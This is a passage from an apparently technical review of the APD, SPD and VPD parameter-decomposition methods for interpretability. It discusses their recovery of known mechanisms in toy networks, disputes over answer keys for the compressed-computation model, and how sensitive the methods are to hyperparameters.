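| 40 features, 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 1.010 ± 0.007 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions, with identity | SPD | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.992 ± 0.010 |
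| 40 features, 10 dimensions, with identity | SPD | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 1.031 ± 0.001 |

APD and SPD both recover the directions correctly, but APD's components are about 7 to 11 per cent too short, while SPD's lengths are within about 1 per cent on the same two models. Braun and colleagues suspected that interference between the features was partly responsible for APD's shortfall. The few selected components have to reproduce the target model's output, including its noise, and each can do this a little better by absorbing small amounts of the other mechanisms.

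APD had more difficulty with the pentagon model than with the 40-feature model, even though the pentagon model is smaller. Braun and colleagues found training on it very brittle, and got their result only after computing attributions from the components' own network instead of the target model. This change did not help in other cases. The 40-feature model is better evidence for both methods, because in ten dimensions chance alone would not produce scores close to theirs.

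Surplus subcomponents were not a problem in SPD's pentagon run. Bushnaq and colleagues gave the method 20, and it used five, one per column, while the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. We know this from the sizes of the subcomponents, since the MMCS would have been 1.000 whether or not those 15 had shrunk.

### The hidden identity matrix

Bushnaq and colleagues designed the identity versions to test for feature splitting. These networks compute ReLU(WᵀIWx + b), where I is the identity matrix. In the pentagon version, this matrix is two-by-two, and all five features pass through it. A transcoder with enough capacity could learn a separate unit for each feature, although the network does the same thing to all of them.

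Requiring the parts to sum to the weights does not rule this out, just as it did not rule out the lookup table. If w₁ to w₅ are the pentagon's arrows, each of length 1, then the five rank-one matrices 0.4 wᵢwᵢᵀ sum to the identity. Each matrix reads and writes along one feature's arrow, so the five look like a tidy decomposition by feature.

When only feature 3 is present, its own matrix returns 0.4 w₃. The other four matrices must supply the remaining 0.6 w₃, which they can do because their vectors are not at right angles to w₃. An input with one feature therefore needs all five parts. Two rank-one parts along any pair of perpendicular axes produce the same output, so the importance penalty is lower for two parts than for five. Preventing splitting requires both the sum constraint and the penalty.

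As Bushnaq and colleagues had predicted, SPD found five subcomponents for W and two for the identity, with the rest negligible. In the larger version, they likewise report 40 for W and 10 for the identity. APD failed to learn the right mechanisms in this model.

The table has no scores for the identity matrix. MMCS would be useless there because any perpendicular pair is as good as any other, so there are no particular columns to match. The evidence for recovery is that the number of parts is right and that they sum to the identity. This is reasonable evidence, but of a different kind from an MMCS of 1.000.

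### An objection to the faithfulness loss

When the SPD paper appeared on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that the faithfulness loss severely limits what the method can find. If the features entering a weight matrix are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, SPD can find an exact basis and give each feature its own part. If there are more features than dimensions, no such split exists, and SPD can only return the matrix's entire linear map. By this reasoning, an n-by-m matrix could never yield more parts than the larger of n and m, so SPD could not separate 500 concepts in a network with layers of 100 and 200 neurons.

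In the discussion, Bushnaq and colleagues replied that this leaves out the nonlinearities. SPD keeps a matrix whole when the network uses it as one linear transformation. If the matrix is followed by a ReLU that is sometimes off, the ReLU can discard the output of some parts on some inputs, and SPD will usually split the matrix. They saw no reason for the proposed limit on the number of parts, but conceded that none of the paper's toy models exceeded it. They offered only a very preliminary result from a tiny language model, which they advised readers not to rely on.

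The identity-matrix experiment fits both the objection and the reply. SPD found five parts in W and two in the identity, and neither count exceeded the matrix's larger dimension. The inputs to W are five separate numbers, one per feature, so they are linearly independent and the objection predicts five parts. The inputs to the identity are five vectors in a plane, which cannot be linearly independent, so the objection predicts that SPD will find the whole map, which takes two rank-one parts. The reply predicts the same numbers because the network applies one operation to everything that passes through the identity.

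The experiment is relevant to whether the whole map is a bad answer. The commenter thought that the important information in such a case lies in five rank-one maps, one for each feature, but the calculation with the five matrices 0.4 wᵢwᵢᵀ shows that these maps cannot operate separately. The authors have the stronger argument on this point if the goal is to learn what the weights do. A reader who wants to know which features pass through the layer will learn nothing from two arbitrary axes and would need a method for studying activations.

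The proposed limit is harder to dismiss. The VPD paper's theoretical example has 64 circuits in layers 21 neurons wide, so a matrix can hold more mechanisms than it has rows or columns, and the limit cannot be a law about networks. But the example does not show that SPD would find those mechanisms, and merging the circuits into eight groups scored just as well. A toy model with a known answer above the limit would settle whether SPD can exceed it, but the SPD paper does not contain one.

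### One hundred functions, fifty neurons

The same dispute arises over the most problematic of the toy models. Braun and colleagues designed a network to perform more computations than it has neurons. It takes 100 input features, each of which is zero unless present. A feature is present with probability 0.01 and then takes a value between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix W_E maps each feature to its own direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. An input matrix W_in maps this space to 50 ReLU neurons, and an output matrix W_out maps the neurons' outputs back to the space, where they are added to the original vector. The transpose of W_E then maps the sum to 100 outputs. For each feature xᵢ, the network should return xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ).

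The copy of xᵢ passes through unchanged, so the 50 neurons appear to need to compute only the 100 ReLU functions. The obvious strategy is to give each neuron one function and ignore the other 50 functions. Ignoring a function produces an average squared error of 1/6 whenever its feature is present, so ignoring half of them gives an average of 1/12 (0.083) per feature. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all 100 features alike, with each function spread over several neurons. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" because they were unsure whether it was the same as computation in superposition.

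For this model, they compared neuron contributions instead of using MMCS. A neuron's contribution for feature i is how strongly it reads the feature multiplied by how strongly it writes to output i. They checked whether some component had the same pattern of contributions as the full network. Like MMCS, this method uses the best-matching component for each function and does not penalize extra components.

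Braun and colleagues gave APD 130 components, expecting some to die during training, and APD found one component for each of the 100 functions. Each contained a piece of both W_in and W_out, so APD had in effect cut the output matrix into about 100 parts. There was some shrinkage, and some components partly performed a second function, but Braun and colleagues still listed this model among those in which APD identified the ground-truth mechanisms "up to a small error".

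Five months later, SPD gave the same result as APD for the input matrix but a different one for the output matrix. It split W_in into 100 subcomponents, each active for one feature. It split W_out into 50, but many of these were active whichever feature was present, so Bushnaq and colleagues treated them as a single rank-50 component that makes up the whole output matrix. They wrote that they had originally been unsure which answer was right, but that the SPD result clearly favoured the single component, and that APD had probably gone wrong because of a poorly chosen top-k value.

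Simple arithmetic supports their diagnosis. An average input has one active feature, and about 63 per cent of inputs have at least one. If the correct answer is one component per active function plus a shared output component whenever anything is active, an average input needs 1 + 0.63 = 1.63 components. Braun and colleagues had set k to 1.28. They reasoned that k should be close to the expected number of active features, then raised it slightly to cover inputs with several. That reasoning holds only if each feature has its own mechanism and no mechanism is shared. With k at 1.28, APD could not activate enough components to give the answer that SPD later gave, so its agreement with the expected answer was partly a result of the choice of k.

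SPD's one-layer run had exactly 100 subcomponents available for each matrix, so it could not have found more than 100 in W_in. Runs on two- and three-layer versions had 400 and 500 available and still used about one per function, which makes this limit less of a concern. In W_out, the one-layer run used only 50 of the 100 available, so capacity does not explain that count. The count does depend on the weight given to the importance penalty, as the next section shows.

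The split of W_in into 100 parts comes from the way the inputs were laid out and would exist whatever the network had learned. One hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions are almost certain to be linearly independent. As the LessWrong commenter pointed out, *any* input matrix of this shape can therefore be split exactly into 100 rank-one parts, one for each feature, even if the matrix is untrained and filled with random numbers. SPD still deserves credit for finding the split.

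### Whether the model computes in superposition

Both decompositions took for granted that the network computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. Jai Bhagat and colleagues tested that assumption in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, whose senior author, Stefan Heimersheim, had also worked on APD. They first worked out what the neurons have to do. The features' directions in the 1,000-dimensional space are only nearly perpendicular, so reading the features back gives a slightly scrambled copy, W_EᵀW_E x, in place of x. The neurons have to make up the difference, and their real target is:

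ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − W_EᵀW_E

M mixes each feature into the outputs of the others. Its entries are typically only about 0.03, but one active feature disturbs 99 other outputs. Left uncorrected, these disturbances would add about 0.033 to the loss per feature, roughly 40% of the naive loss of 0.083.

The accidental mixing gives the network its advantage, even though one would expect this extra work to make the task harder. Bhagat and colleagues showed this with an equivalent network in which they could set M directly. On sparse inputs, the advantage disappeared at M = 0, and when M had random entries, it peaked at a standard deviation of about 0.03. When they removed the mixing from a network trained with it and continued training, the loss immediately rose to the naive level or above. This rules out the possibility that mixing only helps training find a solution that works without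 it.

A plausible explanation is that 50 neurons can reproduce at most 50 directions of a linear map. Without mixing, all 100 directions in the target matter equally, so half of the error has to remain. Mixing makes some directions matter more than others, so a network that reproduces the strongest 50 leaves less error. The trained weights fit this explanation, since the neurons read and write mostly within the 50 strongest directions of I + M. Bhagat and colleagues also built weights from M alone, without training, and these beat the naive loss too, though by less than the trained network did. They say that they have not fully reverse-engineered the trained network.

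The finding weakens the case for SPD's answer for W_out. Bushnaq and colleagues had preferred that answer partly because it agreed with a forthcoming theory of computation in superposition, and this agreement means little if the network does not compute in superposition. In the LessWrong discussion, they accepted that the model was a weaker testbed than they had hoped. SPD's answer could still be right, since a network that mostly approximates one linear map might well use its output matrix as a single part.

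The results on *representation* in superposition are unaffected. Goodfire still credits parameter decomposition with identifying known mechanisms in toy models that "operate on representations in superposition", and the 40-feature model supports this. The compressed-computation model, however, does not support the broader claim that these methods can separate computations that share neurons.

### Fixing the answer key in advance

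Two different answers have been published for how many parts the output matrix of this small network has, and each came from the method being tested. APD returned 100 parts and its developers took that number to be correct, but the accepted answer changed to one after SPD returned a single part. The second answer may well be better, but a method cannot fail a test if the correct answer is revised to match its output. The correct answer has to be fixed before the run, based on the way the network was built, an analysis of its weights that uses no decomposition, or some other source independent of the method.

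A replacement for the compressed-computation model now comes with such an analysis. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) kept the 100 functions and 50 neurons but removed the connection that caused the mixing, and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. Under squared error, one mistake of size 1 adds as much to the loss as 100 mistakes of size 0.1. Under the fourth power, it adds as much as 10,000 of them, which makes ignoring half of the functions a much worse strategy. The network learned all 100 functions about equally well, and its loss was about 1/28 of the naive solution's.

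Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then worked out the mechanism by studying the weights. Each feature switches on its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. The output matrix is almost exactly a scaled pseudoinverse of the input matrix, the closest a matrix of this shape has to an inverse. To check that the sets identify the features, they moved the activity produced by one feature onto the neurons belonging to another. The network's strongest output switched to the second feature every time. A network built from these sets and three adjustable numbers had a loss only 1.13 times that of the trained network.

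This is a much firmer basis for a test, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use it for APD and SPD. However, it still leaves open how to divide the output matrix. One could argue for 100 parts, because each feature is read out along nearly the same neurons that encode it, or for a single part of rank 50, because a pseudoinverse is one linear operation applied to everything. We can know how a network works without knowing how many mechanisms it has, and unless someone commits to an answer before running the decomposition, the argument over W_out could recur. The input matrix still has the old weakness, because its 100 inputs are again linearly independent and any matrix would split by feature.

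The choice of answer key can reverse the ranking of two methods. Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* compares ways of grouping subcomponents into larger components, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree only by chance. On 20 decompositions of networks from the compressed-computation family, grouping subcomponents by joint activity scored 0.99 against labels derived from the weights, while a method based on gradients of the output scored −0.01. On 27 artificial decompositions with planted groups, the gradient method scored 0.36 and grouping by joint activity scored about 0.

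Mayner reasonably treats the second benchmark as a diagnostic and not as a win for the gradient method, because joint activity carried no useful signal there. But the first benchmark is also biased, toward joint activity. Its labels count pieces in different layers as one mechanism if they serve the same input feature, and such pieces tend to be active together. A score of 0.99 shows that joint activity recovers groups defined this way, but it is much weaker evidence about networks whose mechanisms do not correspond one to one with input features.

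Part of the appeal of parameter decomposition is that it might separate a circuit's function from the interference caused by sharing space with other circuits. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has tested this against a ground truth in which the interference is a known component. Such a test would need a network in which researchers know how much of each weight belongs to the computation and how much is interference.

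## Choosing hyperparameters and testing how much they matter

A hyperparameter is a setting that the user fixes before training, such as the weight on one of the losses. The recovery scores for APD and SPD come from tuned runs on networks whose correct decomposition is known, so they show the best these methods can do on such networks. Someone decomposing an unfamiliar network has to choose every setting without a known answer to check against. They need to know how far off a setting can be before the decomposition goes wrong, and what the decomposition looks like when it does.

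### APD: the number of active components

The most awkward setting in APD is k, the average number of components that may be active per input. Take the toy model with 40 features, each present independently on 5 per cent of inputs. An average input has 40 × 0.05 = 2 features, so 2 looks like the right value of k. But most inputs do not have exactly two features. The chance of that is

780 × 0.05² × 0.95³⁸ ≈ 0.28

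where 780 is the number of ways to pick two features out of 40. About 40 per cent of inputs have one feature or none, and 32 per cent have three or more.

If APD activated exactly two components on every input, it would therefore activate the wrong number 72 per cent of the time. When only one feature was present, training would push the two active components to split a single mechanism between them. When four features were present, the two components would have to handle all four, so training would favour components that combine several mechanisms.

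Batch top-k fixes most of this by setting a quota for the whole batch. A batch of 2,048 inputs contains 4,096 features on average, with a standard deviation of only about 62, so a quota of 4,096 is nearly right for every batch. A fixed quota fits small batches less well, because with 64 inputs the standard deviation is nearly 9 per cent of the average.

The user still has to supply the average, and pooling does not help if that average is wrong. Pooling also shares places across inputs, so a component with a slightly larger attribution on one input can displace a faint feature on another, even if the component does nothing useful.

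Braun and colleagues compared two values of k on the network that appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, where one feature is present on average. With k = 1.28, some functions were spread over several components, so allowing only one component when a single feature was present produced large errors for a sizeable minority of features. Lowering k to 1 reduced the number of features with this problem, but more components then performed two complete functions.

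Part of the problem came from letting components have any rank. When Braun and colleagues limited each component to rank one in each layer of the two-layer version, no component could hold two complete functions, and the spreading almost vanished even at k = 1.28. SPD's subcomponents are also limited to rank one.

The choice of k = 1.28 also depends on the batch size, which the APD paper gives inconsistently. Braun and colleagues wanted a batch to almost never contain more features than active components, and they explain the value using batches of 256. Such a batch contains 256 features on average, with a standard deviation of about 16, so allowing 328 active components leaves a margin of 4.5 standard deviations. But their list of training settings gives a batch size of 2,048, for which k = 1.10 would leave the same margin. If 2,048 is correct, most of the extra active components were unnecessary,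 and having extra active components causes functions to spread over several components.

The published values of k do not follow a consistent rule:

| Network | Average number of features present | Published k | k divided by the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.25 | 0.211 | 0.84 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 100 functions, 50 neurons | 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
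| Hand-coded network, 4 functions | 0.2 | 0.2217 | 1.11 |

The result for the 40-feature model is surprising because its k was half the average number of features, yet its MMCS was 0.996. Braun and colleagues do not comment on this. One possible reason is that the strength of a feature varies between 0 and 1, and squared error depends mostly on the strong ones. When k is too small by half, APD can leave out the weaker half of the features with little added error, so it gains little by merging components. In this model at least, k did not have to be close to the true number. The paper gives only one value of k for this model, so it doesn't show how wide the workable range was.

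The developers' accounts of APD's sensitivity also differ. Bushnaq and colleagues call k "hyper-sensitive" in the SPD paper. Braun and colleagues say in the APD paper that the loss weights significantly influenced the outcome and that k had a somewhat smaller influence, while the learning-rate schedule, number of training steps, exponent p and batch size usually made little difference. They add that they did not test this rigorously, and that more uniform settings would probably have worked.

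Their appendices list the settings they used but not the ranges they tried. The ratio of the simplicity weight to the faithfulness weight is 0.7 for the pentagon model, 20 for the 40-feature model and 50 for the hand-coded network. This is a 70-fold range, and there is no rule for choosing a value for a new network.

The hand-coded network was the hardest to tune. Braun and colleagues set its weights so that four switches in the input turn on four different curves, each computed by its own ten neurons. Minor changes to the hyperparameters caused large divergences. They describe the published decomposition as cherry-picked from many runs, which also varied the number of layers and functions. Even in that run, some weights ended up in the wrong component. They suspect the network was hard to tune because it was hand-coded rather than trained, in which case the problem would matter less for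 real networks.

Lee Sharkey, who worked on all three methods, discussed these problems with Filan in episode 41 of the AI safety podcast AXRP. When the number of components was slightly wrong, APD sometimes missed a few features and sometimes failed altogether. Sharkey could not say which setting mattered most, because so many had to be right at once. He thought the 40-feature model was easier to tune than the pentagon model, but "still pretty hard".

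### SPD: the weight on importance

SPD replaces k with β₃, the weight on the importance-minimality loss. This loss penalizes each active subcomponent, whereas k fixes how many components are active. If every feature in the 40-feature model became twice as common, the average number present would rise from 2 to 4 and k would have to change with it. β₃ could stay about the same, because SPD balances the penalty on each subcomponent against its usefulness separately for each input.

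A simplified calculation shows what β₃ does. Suppose that removing a subcomponent entirely causes a squared error E, and that removing part of it changes the output in proportion. A subcomponent with importance g and random source r loses the fraction (1 − g)(1 − r) of its strength. Averaged over r, the squared error is E(1 − g)²/3. With the exponent p = 2, training then minimizes

E(1 − g)²/3 + β₃g²

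and the minimum is at

g = 1 / (1 + 3β₃/E)

A subcomponent that the network needs has a large E. An idle one has a small E, because in superposition it still contributes a little interference. If the two values are 1 and 0.001, the importances are:

| β₃ | Needed subcomponent (E = 1) | Idle subcomponent (E = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

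When β₃ is too low, idle subcomponents look important because keeping them reproduces a little interference. When it is too high, even needed subcomponents get low importances, and the random masks damage the output. Workable values of β₃ lie between the sizes of these two errors, so the range narrows as a network's interference grows. With no interference, any β₃ above zero would work, and Bushnaq and colleagues say the same of an idealized network with no noise in the training loss and unlimited numerical precision.

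They tested this by decomposing the 100-function network with five values of β₃. For each decomposition, they presented one feature at a time at a strength of 0.75 and recorded the importance of every subcomponent.

At the two lowest values, several subcomponents of the input matrix were important for the same feature. At the middle value, the input matrix had one subcomponent per feature, and the output matrix had 50 subcomponents that were active together. At the two highest values, the output matrix split into about one subcomponent per feature, but many of these also had small importances for other features. The importances that should have been 1 were far lower, and both reconstruction losses were high.

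The split matters because the developers had rejected APD's answer for the same matrix on the basis of SPD's 50 jointly active subcomponents. With β₃ set too high, a user would have seen a result much closer to APD's. The high reconstruction losses would have been a warning only to a user who already knew what loss was normal for this network.

About ten months later, much of the splitting turned out to be due to a fault in the implementation. The slope of 0.01 that kept SPD's predictions from getting stuck also let the importance fall slightly below zero, so a raw prediction of −20 gave an importance of −0.2. The mask for that subcomponent could be anything from −0.2 to 1, and at −0.2 the subcomponent was applied with its sign flipped, at a fifth of its strength. Bushnaq and colleagues had considered this harmless, reasoning that a subcomponent with no influence on the output could be scaled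 below zero as well as down to zero.

In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues report that negative masks caused instabilities, and that the splitting at high β₃ "largely disappears" without them. Their forum post announcing VPD calls negative causal importances "a bad idea". They now use a straight-through estimator, which computes the output with one function and the gradients as if it were a slightly different one. The importance never goes below zero, but a stuck prediction still receives one per cent of the gradient whenever that gradient would raise it.

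They do not explain how negative masks led to splitting. One likely route is that the penalty treats every importance below zero as zero, but a negative importance still changes what the subcomponent does. The average mask is 0.4 at an importance of −0.2 and 0.5 at zero. The importance function could therefore adjust a subcomponent's average contribution on each input without increasing the penalty, and this would help more when positive importances are penalized more heavily.

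The correction makes SPD look more robust than the original sweep did, and it strengthens the case for treating the output matrix as one component. But Bushnaq and colleagues describe the new result in one sentence and give no counts or range of β₃. The result also concerns only the splitting. Importances should still fall below 1, because the calculation above predicts this from the penalty alone.

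The effect in the original experiment came from β₃ combined with a particular piece of code, but it looked like an ordinary effect of β₃ because the experiment varied nothing else. Sweeps therefore need repeating when the implementation changes, even if the change seems unrelated to the setting being varied.

Goodfire describes SPD as "much less sensitive to hyperparameter choice" than APD, which is probably true. SPD needed less tuning to succeed on the trained toy models that APD had decomposed, and it also succeeded on some where APD failed. But the SPD paper has no result for the hand-coded network, which was the hardest for APD. The main evidence is how much tuning the developers needed, and no published experiment varies the settings of both methods on the same network and counts how often each succeeds.

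A robust setting can also be hard to find. The published values of β₃ are 0.003 for the pentagon model, 0.0001 for the 40-feature model, 0.00001 for the one- and two-layer networks with 100 functions, and 0.000005 for a three-layer version. The largest is 600 times the smallest. Some of the difference comes from the exponent, which was 1 for the pentagon model and 2 for the others, and some from the size of the errors in each task. Even so, knowing which β₃ worked on one network was little help in choosing it for the next.

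### VPD: the published recipe

VPD has more settings than SPD, but its developers published a recipe for choosing them. These are the values for the 67-million-parameter language model, with the advice and symptoms that Bushnaq and colleagues give for other models:

| Setting | Published value | Advice | If too low | If too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random and adversarial reconstruction weights | 0.5 each | Leave fixed | – | – |
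| Importance weight | 0.0002 | Tune extensively | Too many subcomponents active at once | Decomposition collapses and reconstructs poorly |
| Frequency weight | 0.0001 | Start at half the importance weight | Fewer subcomponents, with several unrelated roles each | Too much pressure toward sparsity |
| Delta penalty | 10⁷ | Raise in steps of 10 | Subcomponents do not sum to the model | Training suffers, but only at extreme values |
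| Main learning rate | 0.00005, falling to a tenth of that | Tune extensively | Not described | Not described |
| Adversarial learning rate | 0.01 | Tune extensively, together with the main rate | Not described | Not described |
| Subcomponents | 38,912 over 24 matrices | Err on the side of too many | Some mechanisms have no subcomponent | Training works less well |

The Delta penalty is the easiest to set because it has a clear target. The user raises it until the model, run with every subcomponent at full strength and Delta removed, gives almost the same output as the original model. A penalty well above that level is also safe.

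Researchers can check the number of subcomponents after a trial run. Bushnaq and colleagues average each subcomponent's importance over a batch and look at the logarithms of these averages, which usually drop sharply between the subcomponents in use and the dead ones. They found this more reliable than counting how often a subcomponent is active at all, since many dead ones have tiny, meaningless importances. VPD worked best when the total number of subcomponents was no more than about twice the number in use.

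The importance and frequency weights have to be tuned together. When importances are all 0 or 1, a subcomponent active at n positions in a batch pays a price per use proportional to

0.0002 × (1 + 0.5 log₂(1 + n))

The penalty per use is 1.5 times the importance weight for a subcomponent used once, 4.3 times for one used at 100 positions, and 8.5 times for one used at all 32,768 positions. The frequency loss is therefore the larger part of the penalty for most subcomponents in regular use. Doubling the frequency weight, with the importance weight unchanged, would raise the penalty for the subcomponent used at 100 positions by 77 per cent. This is why Bushnaq and colleagues suggest lowering the importance weight whenever the frequency weight goes up.

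The best value for each learning rate also depends on the other. The main rate controls how fast the subcomponents and their importances change, and the adversarial rate controls how fast the harmful masks change. With an adversarial rate of 0.01 and three updates per batch, a source needs about 33 batches to move from one end of its range to the other. If the decomposition changes much in that time, the masks will be optimized against an outdated version of it. The ratio of the two rates also changes during the run, because the main rate falls to a tenth of its starting value while the adversarial rate stays constant after a short warm-up.

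A badly chosen adversarial learning rate is dangerous because a weak search finds few harmful masks, which makes the training loss look better. Evaluating with fresh sources guards against this. For that evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues choose the number of steps and the learning rate so that their product is about 2, which lets each source cross its whole range roughly twice. For a deeper model, they suggest more steps at a proportionally lower learning rate.

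They treat the loss under this fresh search as the most important measure, followed by L0, the average number of subcomponents with nonzero importance. L0 has to be judged against the rank of the original matrices. The matrices in the language model's MLP layers (which contain its neurons) have rank 768, so an L0 near 768 for one of them would mean the decomposition had simplified nothing. Early in training, the importance-minimality loss predicts the final L0 better than the current L0 does, which helps a user abandon a bad run before the full 400,000 steps.

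Bushnaq and colleagues usually give the importance network between half and twice as many layers as the target model and make it wider, but they say they have investigated its size less than some other settings. It should be studied more, because the network is large enough to raise doubts about what it might be computing.

### Tuning without an answer key

When Filan asked how the APD team chose k, Sharkey explained that toy models have a known answer, so the team could search for values of k that produced it. This is a reasonable way to find out whether APD can work at all. But using the same runs as evidence that APD would find the right parts of an unknown network is circular, because the team used the known answer to choose the settings.

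Suppose that 5 per cent of reasonable settings lead to the right decomposition. A researcher who tries 50 settings at random on a toy model has a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one that works, and can recognize it because the toy model's mechanisms are known. If the researcher then picks one setting for a language model, it has a 5 per cent chance of working, and the researcher will not know whether it did. It would be true that the method recovers known mechanisms in toy models, but that would not show that a single setting is likely to work on a language model.

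In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest several ways to tune hyperparameters when the correct decomposition is unknown. The masked model should perform almost as well as the original. For a language model, one can judge a drop in performance by how much smaller an ordinary model would have to be to perform that badly. The reconstruction losses should be no larger than interference between mechanisms could plausibly cause, which requires an estimate of that interference. Adding up all the subcomponents at full strength should restore the original performance. On most inputs, at least some importances should be 1, and if none are, β₃ is probably too high.

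These checks catch gross failures, but many settings pass them. Most of the checks can be satisfied by keeping more subcomponents active, and none of them shows when L0 is too high. A user could prefer the lowest L0 that passes, but the amount of reconstruction error they decide to accept would then determine L0.

Their most useful suggestion is to look for mechanisms the user already knows. In a language model's embedding matrix, which turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, every vocabulary item should have its own mechanism. The user could also insert an identity matrix into the model and tune the hyperparameters until the method recovers it as a single component. The embedding matrix could not be used this way in the published VPD run, because Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed only the 28 million parameters outside the embeddings.

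Users have to decide in advance which known mechanisms are for tuning and which are for testing. If a user adjusts β₃ until the decomposition recovers an inserted identity matrix without splitting it, that recovery shows only that the tuning succeeded. Recovering a second mechanism that played no part in the tuning would provide real evidence. The second mechanism should also be of a different kind, because a value of β₃ that suits an operation used on every input may not suit a fact that the model needs once in ten thousand words.

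Filan also suggested that the principle behind APD's losses, that the shortest description is best, might be used to choose the hyperparameters. Sharkey replied that this works only after the user has fixed other quantities, such as how much error to allow and how simple the components must be. Sharkey expected a frontier of best trade-offs and doubted that there would be a single optimum.

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that there is a correct L0, or number of active features, for a sparse autoencoder, and that the autoencoder learns the wrong features if L0 is too low or too high. If L0 is too low, the autoencoder mixes correlated features because this improves reconstruction. If it is too high, the autoencoder finds degenerate solutions that also mix features. Researchers often compare sparse autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against L0, which wrongly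 treats any L0 as acceptable if the error is low enough for that L0.

A low reconstruction error does not guarantee that an autoencoder has found the true features. Suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions and strength 1, B is present in half the cases where A is, and the autoencoder can use only one direction. If it uses A's true direction, it misses B half the time, and the average squared error is 0.5. If it tilts the direction 32 degrees toward B, the error falls to 0.19. Choosing by reconstruction error would therefore favor the tilted direction, which corresponds to neither feature.

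Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also propose a measure that helps to find the correct L0 when the true features are unknown. In toy models, it identified the correct value. In autoencoders trained on language models, it agreed with the L0 that gave the best results for probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a concept from a few features. By this standard, most commonly used sparse autoencoders have too low an L0.

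APD's k is the same kind of quota, and the components that performed two functions at k = 1 look like the same fault. The analogy with SPD and VPD is looser, because they penalize active components instead of setting a quota, their components must sum to the original weights, and a component that mixes two mechanisms must still survive random or adversarial ablations. These differences may well make wrong settings less harmful, but testing this would require an experiment like Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's, with L0 deliberately set above and below the true value. Parameter decomposition also lacks an equivalent of their measure, one that users can compute on any network and that researchers have checked against known answers.

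### What a sensitivity report should contain

Toy models can still provide good evidence about settings if researchers use them to test a rule for choosing those settings. The rule must use only quantities that would be available for a language model. For VPD, the rule might be to choose the highest importance weight that keeps the loss under a fresh adversarial search below a stated limit. The researchers write down the rule, apply it to a toy model without looking at the known answer, and then compare the chosen decomposition with that answer. If the rule works on several toy models that weren't used to design it, there is some reason to trust it on a network whose correct decomposition is unknown.

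Researchers also need to define success before the runs. For the 40-feature model, this could mean an MMCS above 0.99 in both directions, every length within 5 per cent of its true value, and exactly 40 subcomponents of non-negligible size. Otherwise they may be tempted to count a nearly correct run as a success after seeing it.

The sweep should cover a wide range, such as a factor of ten on either side of the chosen value, in multiplicative steps. It has to vary interacting settings together, since changing one at a time would miss combinations such as a high importance weight with a low frequency weight. Five importance weights, three main learning rates, three adversarial rates and five random seeds make 225 runs, which is feasible for networks with 50 neurons.

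The main result should be the share of all runs, including those that diverged, that recovered the answer. A second figure should give the same share for only the runs that the rule selected. A method might succeed in only 10 per cent of the sweep and still be dependable if the rule nearly always selects runs from that 10 per cent. It would be more useful than a method that succeeds in 60 per cent of the sweep when the rule picks out successful runs no better than chance.

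The number of runs also matters. The 95 per cent lower confidence bound on the true success rate is only 37 per cent after three successes in three runs, but 86 per cent after twenty successes in twenty runs.

None of the papers that introduced APD, SPD and VPD contains such a report. Braun and colleagues list all their settings, compare two values of k and admit to the cherry-picked run, but they do not count failures. Bushnaq and colleagues come closer in the SPD paper, where they sweep β₃ and describe what goes wrong when it is too low or too high. But they swept only that setting, on one network, and judged the right value by whether it gave the expected number of parts. They also say that the results for the superposition models held up across random seeds, while those for the two- and three-layer networks were sensitive to the seed, but they do not say how many runs succeeded in either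 case.

The VPD paper is the most useful for starting a new decomposition, because Bushnaq and colleagues give the recipe and release their code, configuration and training logs. They also trained versions with different seeds, different numbers of subcomponents and no adversarial loss. But the runs they list do not include a sweep of the importance weight or either learning rate, the three settings they say need the most tuning.

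A full sweep on a language model would take a lot of compute, since one run takes 400,000 steps. A smaller test would be to halve and double each of those three settings in turn, which takes six extra runs, and check whether the main findings about the model still hold. Until someone does this, users have one set of values that worked once on a language model, but no measurement of how much they can change them.

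## Applying the methods to deeper and larger networks

### Mechanisms spread over several layers

Braun and colleagues were the first to test depth, dividing the 50 neurons of their 100-function network between two consecutive blocks of 25. The trained network computes each function with neurons from both blocks, so a correct component has to contain weights from both. APD came close to the correct components, though it merged some functions, but its sensitivity to hyperparameters made deeper networks unmanageable. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a two-block network of this kind and a new three-block network that computes 102 functions with 51 neurons, 17 per block.

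SPD decomposed the two- and three-block networks in the same way as the one-block network. It split each input matrix into one subcomponent per function, and the subcomponents for a given function were important on the same inputs in every block. The output subcomponents of all the blocks were active together, so they formed one component, with rank 50 in the two-block network and 51 in the three-block network.

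In the two-block network, Bushnaq and colleagues compared each neuron's contribution to a function in the target model with its contribution in the matching subcomponents, and found that the subcomponents' values were systematically a little too high. If the subcomponents sum to the original weights, other subcomponents must be subtracting the excess, so SPD had not fully separated the functions. The one-block and three-block networks did not show this skew, so depth alone cannot explain it. Bushnaq and colleagues say they do not understand it and suspect poorly chosen hyperparameters.

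These networks are also an easy test of depth. Each block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so each can compute part of the answer directly from the input, without using the result of an earlier block. Because the networks have the same task and architecture as the one-block version, they probably share the accidental mixing of inputs that made its answer key doubtful.

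### Small transformers

Some tasks force a network to use its layers in order. Christensen and Smith chose such a task for their toy transformer, which has two attention layers with one head each and no neurons. In an attention layer, the query and key matrices determine which earlier positions each position reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies.

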